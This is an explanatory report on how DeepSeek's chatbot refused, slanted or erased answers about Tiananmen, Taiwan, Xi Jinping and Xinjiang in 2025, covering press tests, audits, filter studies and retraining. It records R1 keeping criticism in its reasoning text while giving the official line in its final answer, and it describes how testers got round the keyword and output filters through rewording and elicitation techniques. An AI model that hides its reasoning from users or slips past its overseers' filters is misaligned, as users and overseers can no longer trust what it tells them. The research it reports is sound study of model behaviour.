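# DeepSeek's chatbot refusing and erasing answers on Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi Jinping in 2025

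## What did DeepSeek's chatbot refuse or erase in January 2025?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 15 January 2025 it launched a free phone app, a chatbot running on its V3 language model (DeepSeek, 2025). Five days later it released R1, a newer model that it said performed on a par with OpenAI's o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). By 27 January the app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's free chart in the United States, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025). Shares in American technology companies tumbled, Leung (2025) reported for the Associated Press (AP) in *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek's chatbot sparks discussion about AI competition*, and observers wondered whether DeepSeek had matched the leading American firms at a fraction of the cost. Many people outside China were now using a Chinese chatbot for the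 first time, and within days users and journalists were publishing examples of questions it would not answer.

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its maker. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. DeepSeek published them under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, along with six smaller "distilled" models trained on R1's outputs. Most people instead used the hosted app, which here means DeepSeek's own website and phone app, where the company's servers run the model and can add filters around it. Programmers could also reach R1 on those servers from their own software, through an interface called an API. Unlike V3, R1 writes out its working, called the reasoning text, before it gives a final answer, and users of the hosted app could read it. They apparently got R1 only if they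 switched on a mode called DeepThink, and V3 otherwise, which matters when comparing the tests.

Most of those tests began with subjects that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, controls tightly. In 1989 soldiers shot and killed hundreds, possibly thousands, of demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Mainland censors suppress mention of the killings, and Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Won't Address Tiananmen. Here's What to Know* (2025) traces today's Chinese security state partly to that summer. Taiwan has its own government, military and currency, but Beijing regards it as a breakaway province and is prepared to take it by force. Xi Jinping is China's president and the CCP's leader, and censors protect him even from teasing. Leung notes that they once briefly blocked searches for Winnie the Pooh because internet users liked to compare Xi to the character.

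### Refusals, official statements and vanishing answers

The app refused to answer some questions. In *How DeepSeek and ChatGPT differed in our hands-on test* (31 January 2025), an Axios reporter asked it what happened in China on 4 June 1989. The app replied that it could not answer, and that it was an assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses." ChatGPT described the crackdown, and so did a copy of R1 that the American company Perplexity hosted. Agence France-Presse (AFP) got the same refusal from the app in a test that the Taipei Times printed. When AFP asked what it knew about Xi Jinping, the app suggested talking about something else, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump in detail, including criticism of his attempts to "undermine democratic norms".

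The app answered other questions, but in the voice of the Chinese government. Hong Kong Free Press' *'Let's talk about something else'* (2025), first published on 28 January, reports that when asked whether Taiwan is a country, the app replied that the island had been an inalienable part of China's "sacred territory" since ancient times, and added, "We are committed to the great cause of peaceful reunification". In Leung's test for AP, the app also said "we" when asked about relations between the United States and China. It answered that "we hope that the United States will work with China", and repeated phrases that a Chinese Foreign Ministry official had used at a news conference in 2021.

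The third behaviour, in which the app wrote an answer and then erased it, drew the most attention. On 27 January, Meyer (2025) reported for Fortune, in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, that when a user asked R1 in the hosted app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it began to type out information about the massacre. The text then disappeared and was replaced by "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." The app also erased an answer about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, after several paragraphs on human rights violations. AFP saw a list of alleged abuses in Xinjiang, accurate as far as it went, vanish after a couple of seconds. When McCarthy asked R1 about Hong Kong's 2019 protests for CNN, in *DeepSeek is giving the world a window into Chinese censorship*, one answer mentioned a "significant erosion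 of civil liberties" before it disappeared. Tangermann reported for Futurism that Reddit users could trigger the erasure by asking about a "famous picture" of a man with groceries, meaning the man who stood in front of the tanks in 1989.

These erased answers tell more than the refusals do. A refusal is compatible with a model that has learned nothing about the subject. The text that users glimpsed was detailed, often critical of Beijing and in the main correct, so the information was in the model and something kept it from the reader. (Where that something sat is a separate question, which takes tests outside the hosted app to settle.)

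In Sherwood News' *A free, powerful Chinese AI model just dropped*, a reporter asked R1 twice about the treatment of Uyghurs. R1's reasoning text before the second answer said that the user might want outside reports on human rights, "but my guidelines require me to present China's official stance." The final answer praised Beijing's policies of ethnic equality. When the reporter asked what the guidelines were, R1 produced more reasoning text, which was then replaced by the line about its current scope. AFP got a similar statement from the app, that it was "programmed" to give responses in line with the government's official position. Neither statement is good evidence that a written rule existed, because a language model can produce plausible text about itself whether or not it is true. But the Sherwood News transcript does show that criticism appeared in the reasoning text and not in the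 final answer.

### Why the testers got different results

Reporters got different answers from the chatbot even on the same question, most clearly on Taiwan. Hong Kong Free Press and AP both got China's official position, stated as fact. AFP's reporter saw the app write that "many people" on the island consider it a sovereign nation, then quickly remove the sentence. When asked a follow-up question about reunification, the app gave the official position and added that efforts at independence were "doomed to fail". In *What questions will China's DeepSeek not answer?*, a test for the German broadcaster DW, Li (2025) got a 662-word analysis in English that treated Taiwan as independent in practice though not widely recognised in law, but it disappeared after a few seconds.

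Testers also got conflicting results on other topics. McCarthy saw a critical answer on the Hong Kong protests disappear, but Hong Kong Free Press got one that stayed on screen and ended with confidence in "the strong leadership of the central government". Li received a clear answer of about 700 words in English on why the CCP had banned the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, while Hyperallergic's *"Who Is Ai Weiwei?" DeepSeek Refuses to Say* reports a refusal as its main finding. The wording of the Tiananmen refusals also varied. Besides the two already quoted, McCarthy and Sherwood News received a third, in which the app was "not sure how to approach this type of question yet" and offered to chat about math, coding and logic.

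The chatbot's answers depended partly on the language of the question. When Li asked the same questions in Chinese and English, the Chinese replies were mostly refusals or the official line, while the English replies were more often frank, though some soon disappeared. In Chinese, the chatbot ignored three of four further political questions about Taiwan and answered the other with slogans. In English, it answered all four at 630 to 780 words each, but the app deleted one answer within two seconds. On the camps in Xinjiang, the Chinese reply described "vocational education and training centers", while the English reply used terms such as "mass detention" and then disappeared. The chatbot would not discuss Tiananmen or Xi by name in either language, though Li found that writing "China" in place of "Xi Jinping" sometimes got a response.

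The choice of model probably accounts for more. McCarthy compared V3 with R1 and found that some of V3's answers leaned more heavily on China's official stance. AFP, AP and Hong Kong Free Press do not say which model they used, but a reporter who opened the app and simply started typing would apparently have been using V3. That would fit the pattern fairly well, with official statements coming from V3 and erased answers from R1. But the choice of model does not explain why, when both asked R1 about the Uyghurs, Meyer saw violations typed out and deleted while Sherwood News got praise for the government. Chatbots also vary from one try to the next, and these were reporters' trials without counts of each result, so they show that all three behaviours occurred but not how often.

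The choice of questions also limits the tests. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) observed that journalists tended to ask about the "Three T's", Tiananmen, Taiwan and Tibet, which are so obviously off limits that a refusal was bound to follow. A few testers tried other subjects. The Diplomat (2025) asked about the history of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign of political purges between 1966 and 1976, and got a refusal. The app then would not let the reporter submit the question "Why can't you answer this question?" Li's Chinese-language questions about everyday life in Taiwan revealed more. A request for travel tips brought one paragraph that opened by calling Taiwan an inseparable part of China. Another answer falsely said that Taiwan's schools were "dedicated to nurturing socialist successors", and the chatbot called Taiwan's highest mountain "the highest peak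 in Eastern China". Nothing visibly disappears in replies like these, and a reader who did not know Taiwan might not notice anything wrong.

DeepSeek offered no explanation in these reports. CNN asked the company for comment and printed none.

### NewsGuard's audit of 29 January

NewsGuard, an American firm that rates the reliability of news sources, published two audits of the chatbot on consecutive days. The audits used different questions and measured different things, but people often conflate their figures.

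*DeepSeek Debuts with 83 Percent 'Fail Rate'* (Wang, Lin and Sadeghi, 2025) reports the audit of 29 January, in which NewsGuard reused the prompts from its December 2024 monthly check of chatbots. The prompts were based on ten false claims then circulating in the news. DeepSeek's chatbot repeated the false claim in 30% of its answers, gave a non-answer in 53% and debunked the claim in 17%. NewsGuard counts both repeated claims and non-answers as failures, so the fail rate was 83%. Ten Western chatbots had averaged 62% in December, and DeepSeek tied for tenth place out of eleven. NewsGuard emailed DeepSeek twice about the findings and got no response.

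The sample was small, probably about 30 answers. NewsGuard's full report, which Meeker (2025) forwarded to a public mailing list in *Fwd*, mentions nine answers containing false information, and nine is 30% of 30. That total fits ten claims put in three styles: an innocent question, a leading question, and a request that someone trying to spread the falsehood might make. The 53% would then be 16 answers, and the debunkings would be five. The Decoder's *Deepseek chatbot fails fact-checking test just like other chatbots* gives the number of prompts as 300, which cannot be right for DeepSeek alone but would be about right for the ten chatbots of December combined.

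Eight of the nine false answers came from the third style of prompt. In one of them, NewsGuard asked for an article on how Russia could build 25 Oreshnik missiles a month, a distortion of a Ukrainian estimate of 25 a year, and the chatbot wrote 881 words. This is a weakness, but NewsGuard found that the other chatbots were also most vulnerable to this kind of prompt. The Decoder points out that the eleven chatbots repeated falsehoods between about 3% and 80% of the time, and that DeepSeek's 30% was among the better results. DeepSeek ranked lower overall because of its non-answers, and The Decoder reasonably argues that not answering is better than making something up.

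The chatbot's knowledge cutoff explains many of the non-answers. It repeatedly gave the cutoff as October 2023, and several of the claims concerned December 2024. It had no information about Luigi Mangione, whom American prosecutors had charged that month with killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. It also said Bashar al-Assad was still in power in Syria, weeks after his government had fallen. In AP's test that same week, ChatGPT gave the same cutoff, and both chatbots named Joe Biden as the current president. It is also uncertain which model NewsGuard tested. McCarthy and The Decoder identify it as V3, while Meyer (2025), in *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation*, took it to be R1, and NewsGuard's text names neither. The Decoder adds that the test ran without internet access, and that web search and R1's reasoning might have improved the score considerably.

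The 83% figure does not measure how often the chatbot censored answers. Most of the claims had nothing to do with China, and a model with no political restrictions but equally old training data could have scored nearly as badly.

On three of the ten claims in NewsGuard's audit, the chatbot stated the Chinese government's position although the prompt had not mentioned China. This is better evidence than the audit's headline figure, which does not show it. When NewsGuard asked whether a Ukrainian drone had caused the crash of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight on 25 December 2024, the chatbot said in part that the Chinese government "consistently advocates for the respect of international law". When asked about the assassination of a Syrian chemist who apparently never existed, it described China's principle of non-interference and added what "we" hope for Syria. Nine of the ten Western chatbots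 had repeated the chemist story as true, so on accuracy alone DeepSeek's reply was less harmful. But missing data does not explain these replies, because a lack of information about a plane crash would not lead a model to state Beijing's foreign policy instead.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, argued in Kant's Reuters report on the audit that all this was beside the point. He said DeepSeek was important because it could answer any question at a thirtieth of the usual cost. He may be right about the company's commercial importance, but the low cost is also a reason to care about the official statements, since cheap answers reach more people.

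### NewsGuard's audit of 30 January

The next day's audit, *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine* (Wang, Sadeghi and Lin, 2025), tested the chatbot on 15 false claims from NewsGuard's database: five Chinese, five Russian and five Iranian. The chatbot advanced the false claim in 35% of its answers. It framed 60% of its answers from the Chinese government's perspective, including some that did not repeat the false claim and some that responded to prompts that never mentioned China.

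The 60% figure is much closer than the 83% figure to what the journalists were looking for, but it measures official framing, not refusal or erasure. NewsGuard also chose claims linked to three governments, so the figure would presumably be far lower for ordinary questions.

The comparison with Western chatbots is limited. NewsGuard gave the same ten Western chatbots only three of the 15 claims, one for each country, and none of their answers took Beijing's side. The gap between that result and DeepSeek's 60% is too wide to be explained by the choice of claims alone, and it is consistent with what AP and Hong Kong Free Press saw when they asked ChatGPT the same questions. But because only one of the three claims concerned China, the audit doesn't show how often those chatbots would adopt official Chinese framing across a broader set. It also has no Western figure for all 15 claims to compare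 with DeepSeek's 35%.

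## Was the blocking in the app or in the model itself?

The blocking was in both. Separate software on DeepSeek's servers stopped some questions from reaching the model and erased some answers. The model itself, R1, had also learned in training to answer many political questions with official statements, so it could do this even when run outside DeepSeek's servers.

The software on the servers had an input filter and an output filter. The input filter checked a question before the model answered it. The output filter checked the answer while the model was writing it, and could stop and erase it. The question "Who is the leader of China?" helps tell the two filters apart because it looks harmless, but any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name.

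### The filters around the app

At a security conference in February 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues presented *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study of DeepSeek's website and four other Chinese chatbots. They wrote 80 sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese censorship and put each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. They ran every query five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, each time in a new chat. DeepSeek's site was running V3 with web search switched on. The researchers also decrypted the traffic between their own browser and the companies' servers to compare what the servers sent with what stayed on the screen.

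The question about China's leader usually got past DeepSeek's input filter. V3 started to answer, and the servers sent the text to the browser in small pieces. The answer ended with a label meaning "content filter" instead of the usual one meaning that the model had finished, and the site replaced the text with an error message. This happened in at least four of the five runs in each language, and the researchers attributed the blocking to Xi's name in the answer. They print the erased text only for Alibaba's Qwen, which blocked the same question. Qwen's servers had sent two plain sentences naming Xi as leader and president, while the user saw a warning about inappropriate content.

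This is probably also how answers came to vanish in January, although most of those reports concerned R1 and not V3.

DeepSeek blocked 88 of the 240 queries at least once, the third most of the five services. Baidu's chatbot blocked 186, Moonshot's Kimi 117, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14. Of DeepSeek's 88, 28 were in English and 30 in each form of Chinese. Li's test for DW had found DeepSeek's chatbot much franker in English. If the filters blocked about as much in both languages, that difference probably came from the model. Li used different questions, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

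If the input filter blocked a query once, it blocked it in all five runs, and every blocked query contained a word or combination of words that set off the filter on its own. This looks like the keyword matching that Chinese internet companies have used for many years. In Chinese, the filter blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June.

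The output filters were inconsistent. Across the five services, 349 queries had an answer blocked at least once, but only 29 of them were blocked this way in every run, nine of them on DeepSeek. This is roughly as expected, since a model words its answer differently each time and only some versions will contain whatever triggers the filter.

One of the study's figures for DeepSeek seems to have the wrong label. The text gives 143 input blocks, spread over 70 queries. But if input blocks recurred in all five runs, 70 queries would have produced 350 of them, and 143 is not even a multiple of five. Ablove and colleagues also give output blocks as 62.2% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks, which comes to 143. So 143 is probably the number of output blocks, and the site erased answers more often than it turned away questions. (Their breakdown of blocks by search doesn't quite fit either reading, so the exact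 split is uncertain.)

DeepSeek's site often erased an answer after nearly all of it had reached the user's device. Interrupted answers were on average close in length to complete ones. Web search seems to have made blocking more likely. The site rarely completed a search, but when it did, it gave an answer only 22% of the time, compared with 88% when it skipped the search. It blocked 28 of the 33 runs in which the search results included Wikipedia pages. Perhaps the web pages brought sensitive names and facts into the answers. Or the site may have mostly searched for questions about current politics, which it would have blocked more often anyway.

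DeepSeek also applied these filters to users outside China. In February 2025, the researchers tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the blocking set up in the same way.

Some refusals on the site involved no filter. In 36 cases, V3 wrote only that it could not answer and was designed to be "helpful and harmless", and the traffic contained no sign of a block. Axios got the same sentence from the app in January when it asked about 4 June 1989, so that refusal probably came from the model too. The filter probably produced the message about the app's "current scope", which replaced half-written answers.

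### DeepSeek's own description, and the API

An appendix to DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a "risk control system" of this kind for the company's official service. After each exchange, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to V3 with instructions to check them against eleven safety standards. It then uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the exchange.

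One of the eleven standards is that answers should comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". The others cover topics such as violence, pornography, investment advice and ways around network restrictions. None of them mentions Xi, Taiwan or Tiananmen, and DeepSeek does not publish the keyword list. The erasure of political answers presumably comes under the standard on local policies.

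This description fits the erased answers better than the blocked questions. A review after an exchange cannot stop a question before the model begins to answer, and it doesn't easily explain answers that broke off halfway. DeepSeek may have left part of the system out of the description, or may have changed the system, since the appendix includes test results from April 2025.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the system on 1,120 of its own safety questions. With this outer layer on, R1's refusals rose from 5.6% to 27.3% and its unsafe answers fell from 25.2% to 8.5%. The questions covered discrimination, crime, harm and ethics but had no category for politics, so the figures do not show how much political content the system removed.

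DeepSeek's API also blocked some requests. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara used it to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took the topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. Four requests returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned a blank. That is under 2% of the topics, far below the share of queries that Ablove and colleagues saw blocked on the website, though the two studies used different questions and models.

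Qiu and colleagues were more interested in what R1's reasoning text included but its final answer left out. For 72 topics, or 11%, the reasoning text used at least one of the topic's keywords and the final answer used none. This never happened with 20 comparison topics unrelated to Chinese politics. The pattern resembles the Sherwood News transcript, in which criticism of China's treatment of Uyghurs appeared only in the reasoning text. On DeepSeek's own servers, either the model or a further filter could have made the change, and the pattern does not show which one did.

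They also tried to work out what R1 would have answered without any suppression. They gave R1's reasoning text to V3 as a new prompt and treated V3's reply as the "expected" answer. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's, while R1 made more use of words like "innovation" that are common in the CCP's newspaper, the People's Daily. This is weaker evidence because V3 is a different model with restrictions of its own, and a model given a page of reasoning may well comment on it, which would bring in words like "objective" whatever the topic.

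### The model without the filters

Testing what R1 does by itself requires running it outside DeepSeek's servers. The large tests of this kind did not include the question about China's leader.

Promptfoo, a company that makes software for testing language models, published an early test. In *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek*, its chief executive, Webster, describes sending 1,360 prompts to R1 on subjects that the CCP was likely to censor, with about 20 prompts per subject. About 85% got canned answers, meaning stock refusals or government-style statements without any reasoning text. Webster counted these by checking whether the reasoning text was missing. The prompts went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies that host models. Webster does not name the host, and DeepSeek's own servers may have answered some or all of the prompts, so the test does not cleanly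 separate the model from the filters.

A bigger problem with the prompts is that a Western model refused most of them too, so Webster's 85% is little help in comparing R1 with Western models. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that o3-mini-high, a reasoning model from OpenAI, refused about 83% of the 1,156 published prompts. Many of them ask for help with harmful acts and merely have China as their setting, so a chatbot with no political restrictions might refuse them. Webster's figure may still be right as a description of R1. When one of his prompts asked how to get around media restrictions to broadcast pro-independence messages in Taipei, R1 replied with a paragraph on peaceful reunification, which is not an ordinary safety refusal.

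Naseh and colleagues therefore built a new set of prompts. They used 1,965 deleted articles in the China Digital Times archive to draw up 96 sensitive topics. They collected questions on these topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They threw out every question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 flagged as unsafe. Finally, they put the remaining questions to R1 and kept the 10,030 that it censored.

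The 10,030 prompts were included because R1 censored its answers to them, so they can't be used to work out how often R1 censors overall, but they do show what form the censorship took. R1 gave a positive statement about China in 97.3% of cases and plainly refused in only 2.7%. Xi was the person who came up most often. When the researchers asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, R1 skipped its reasoning and wrote that Taiwan had always been part of China's "sacred territory", a phrase that Hong Kong Free Press had also got from the app. When they asked about the significance of Tiananmen Square, R1 gave the "helpful and harmless" refusal, word for word. These matches are good evidence that much of what reporters saw in January came from the model, with the filters adding the erasures.

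To measure censorship by topic, the researchers ran a separate test with 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics, or 2,880 in all. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and more than 90% of the questions on 86 of them. The lowest rate was two-thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962. Naseh and colleagues don't describe screening these questions against other models, so some may be ones that any chatbot would refuse. The topics also came from a list of what Chinese censors delete, so the test doesn't show that R1 censored most questions about China.

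The high rates in *R1dacted* are hard to reconcile with the much lower rates that Qiu and colleagues found on topics from the same archive. Qiu and colleagues mistakenly suggest that the high rates came from distilled models with stricter moderation, when they came from R1 itself. Part of the gap must come from how the two studies measured censorship. An official statement on Taiwan that repeats the word "Taiwan" counts as an on-topic answer in Qiu and colleagues' study and as a censored one in *R1dacted*. But measurement can't explain the whole gap, because R1 wrote on-topic reasoning for every topic on which it gave Qiu and colleagues an answer, while the canned answers in *R1dacted* had no reasoning at all. Asking for a comment on a topic may have triggered fewer canned answers than asking a direct question, or DeepSeek may have run the model differently on its API. Neither study tests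 these explanations.

### Why people who ran it at home disagreed

In the first weeks, people who ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines gave conflicting accounts. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* relayed a report from an X user whose local copy repeated official lines. Fortune (2025) found that a local version with eight billion parameters answered questions about Tiananmen, the Uyghurs and Xi.

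Both accounts can be true, because people were using the name "R1" for different models. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. The six distilled models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. Their official names all begin with "DeepSeek-R1-Distill", so they were easy to mistake for the full R1.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to all six distilled models. The models gave canned answers or refusals to between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, mostly on Tiananmen. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) had planned to include the largest distilled Llama model in their study of censored models, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, but dropped it because it produced falsehoods far less often than R1. A person who got a frank answer about Tiananmen from a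 small downloaded version therefore learned very little about R1.

The distilled models could easily have picked up the censorship. In a further experiment, Naseh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The model then censored 191 of 200 new prompts about Taiwan, and some on other Chinese topics, while its scores on mathematics and science tests barely fell. If 30 examples are enough, then DeepSeek's distillation data, about 800,000 examples, probably contained very few canned answers. The experiment also makes it plausible that R1 acquired the behaviour in post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to answer and what to refuse, since few examples would have been needed.

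V3 falls between R1 and the distilled models. Naseh and colleagues ran it on Microsoft's cloud, away from DeepSeek's filters, and it censored 13.4% of the same prompts. They had picked prompts that R1 failed on, which biases the comparison against R1, but the gap is wide. The result counts against the idea that the official statements in January came mainly from V3 and the erased answers from R1, since R1 could produce official statements too. But McCarthy compared the two models in January and found some of V3's answers closer to the official line, so the difference may depend heavily on the question.

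Other Chinese developers split the blocking between the service and the model differently. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, nearly all the blocking was in the service. The model clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's own website.

### What the model knows

The answers erased in January had already suggested that the model had more information than it gave users. Ablove and colleagues, Webster, and Naseh and colleagues also found that the blocks they studied could be bypassed, and bypassing them often produced detailed answers.

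Casademunt and colleagues tested the point more directly, mainly on Alibaba's Qwen3 models but also on R1-0528, an update of R1 from May 2025. They prepared 90 questions on 12 censored topics, with more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might mention. The Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods, but sometimes answered the same question correctly. The researchers then used several techniques for drawing out honest answers, none of which supplied any information about the topics. Over ten attempts at each question, one small Qwen model went from giving 26% of the facts to giving 73%. Those facts must already have been in the model. R1-0528 also gave considerably more of them, although no technique got rid of false answers entirely. (The researchers had picked questions that Qwen3 tended to get wrong, so the low starting scores are not typical of all questions about China.)

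A model's answers can also lean towards Beijing when nobody has trained it to censor anything. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study published in Nature, found more than three million documents linked to Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of training text. Osmonbekov (2026) describes the results for Fortune in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*. The researchers also took Llama 2, which had seen little or no such material, and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news items. Nearly 80% of the time, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's. After 64,000 items, it described China as a democracy, whereas the original had called it an autocracy.

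Waight and colleagues could not retrain commercial models this way, so they asked those models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus. This evidence is less conclusive than the Llama experiment, because Chinese and English training text differ in many ways besides the amount of state media. The tests are also fairly old. Messing, a co-author, dates them to 2023 and 2024, and has since found that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than those in the study.

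Slanted training text does not explain R1's canned answers very well, because it should slant the reasoning too. Those answers came with no reasoning and in nearly fixed wording, which points to deliberate post-training. Subtler distortions are harder to trace to a source. When the chatbot told Li that Taiwan's highest mountain was "the highest peak in Eastern China", the phrase could have come from post-training or from Chinese text in the training data, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

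## Can the censorship be removed, and did later models keep it?

Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, other developers could train it to answer questions it had refused, and one company did so within a month. The retrained model stopped refusing, but its answers seem to have been less accurate than those R1 could give. DeepSeek's own later models kept the censorship, and the first major update to R1 was stricter than the original when users wrote in Chinese.

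### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025, Perplexity, an AI search company, released the weights of R1 1776, a retrained version of R1 named after the year of American independence. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. Human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier, a program that sorts text, to recognise those topics in several languages, and used it to select 40,000 prompts. It paired each prompt with a factual answer that included reasoning in R1's style, then trained R1 on these pairs to make it more likely to answer in the same way.

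R1's canned answers had no reasoning text, so the reasoning in the new examples may have mattered as much as the facts. Perplexity did not disclose where those facts came from. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity called finding accurate, well-reasoned answers one of its biggest challenges.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 prompts in several languages, and people and AI models judged whether each answer was evasive or censored. They rated none of its answers as censored, compared with about 85% for the original R1, about 73% for V3, 5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for GPT-4o. V3's rate is far above the 13.4% that Naseh and colleagues found, perhaps because Perplexity also counted evasive answers.

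The retraining did little or no damage to R1's other abilities. R1 1776 scored 79.8% on a high-school mathematics competition, compared with 80.96% for the original, and the two were within a few tenths of a percentage point on three other tests of language and mathematics. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model's download page, concludes that the retraining "had no impact on its core reasoning capabilities". The page also describes the model as unbiased and accurate, but tests of mathematics and general knowledge are not enough to establish that.

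Naseh and colleagues tested that claim independently. They gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored, and it refused none. They also compared the two models' answers to 600 of the prompts, after getting the original R1 to answer by making it reason first. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's answer in 58% of cases and R1 1776's in 42%. The reasoning model o3 chose the original's in 62.5% and R1 1776's in 37.5%.

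One of the prompts concerned Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident. R1 1776 answered it but got parts of his biography wrong. It wrote that he had been a student leader in the Tiananmen protests and had co-written Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both statements false. Qin's activism began with the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed Charter 08 but did not write it. The original R1 had got this right.

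With 600 prompts, the gaps are too wide to be chance. But the judges had to pick one answer from each pair, so the figures don't show how often either model was wrong or whether the errors were serious. The judges could also be wrong, and the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they were comparing Perplexity's method with their own. GPT-4.1 also rated the original R1's answers as closer to those of o3-mini-high in about 70% of cases. This mainly shows that the answers resembled another OpenAI model's, though the researchers treat it as a sign of lower bias.

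It is unclear why retraining would make answers less accurate. Some of the 40,000 training answers may have contained errors, or the training may have led R1 to answer confidently about obscure people even when it had little information about them.

### Does the censorship spread to models trained on DeepSeek's answers?

Developers who want a cheap, specialised model often use DeepSeek's answers to train a different model instead of retraining DeepSeek's own. The news site Semafor reported a test of this by CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026). CTGT used the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, to train a version of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model. It then asked both V4 Flash and the new model 152 pairs of questions. Each pair had one question about China and a similar one that was not about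 China, which helped separate political censorship from general caution.

V4 Flash refused many of the questions about China or gave answers that favoured the government, but the new model did not pick up this behaviour. Asked about detention camps for Uyghurs, V4 Flash answered that there was no evidence they existed, while the new model answered that the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT's *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship* reports that the new model behaved just like GPT-OSS, the American model it was built on.

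Semafor's headline overstates the experiment. CTGT showed that an American model did not acquire censorship, much as the distilled models of January 2025 had acquired almost none, but it did not remove censorship from a DeepSeek model. It tested only one pair of models, and it had designed the new one for financial reasoning. CTGT also sells distilled models, although it told Semafor that none of them are based on Chinese models.

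The censorship can spread to other models through training examples that contain it. Naseh and colleagues showed this with 30 of R1's answers about Taiwan, and it may also have happened outside the laboratory. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), an article on a Czech news site, describes tests by the German company Aleph Alpha on Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. This American model gave the CCP's line in 17% of its answers to questions on sensitive subjects. Aleph Alpha attributes this to about 3,500 training examples written by DeepSeek and Qwen models, out of 9.3 million, a share small enough for a company to overlook easily. Aleph Alpha did not prove that these examples were the cause, but its explanation fits the Taiwan experiment.

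Retraining a Chinese model can also leave some of the original slant in place. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study for the testing company Vals AI, found that some retrained versions of Qwen endorsed official positions less often than the originals did but still sometimes showed the old slant.

### R1-0528 and the other models of 2025

DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, on 28 May 2025. SpeechMap, a non-profit that tracks what chatbots will discuss, asked several Chinese models 50 politically sensitive questions about China in English, Chinese and Finnish. An AI model sorted the replies into complete answers, evasions and refusals. China Media Project reports that, in Chinese, the original V3 answered 52% of the questions completely, the original R1 answered 30%, and R1-0528 answered 2%, or one question.

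Most of the other replies in Chinese evaded the question with official statements, sometimes even when the subject was not China. When China Media Project asked in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, R1-0528 replied that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. It answered the same question in detail in English. SpeechMap found R1-0528 slightly more open in English than the original R1, although it gave the official position on some territorial claims in English too.

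China Media Project suggests that DeepSeek tightened the model's censorship because Chinese officials had begun to rely on the model. By the end of February, one monitoring service had counted 72 local governments adapting DeepSeek's models for public services. The timing fits this explanation but is only circumstantial evidence, and DeepSeek has not said why the model changed.

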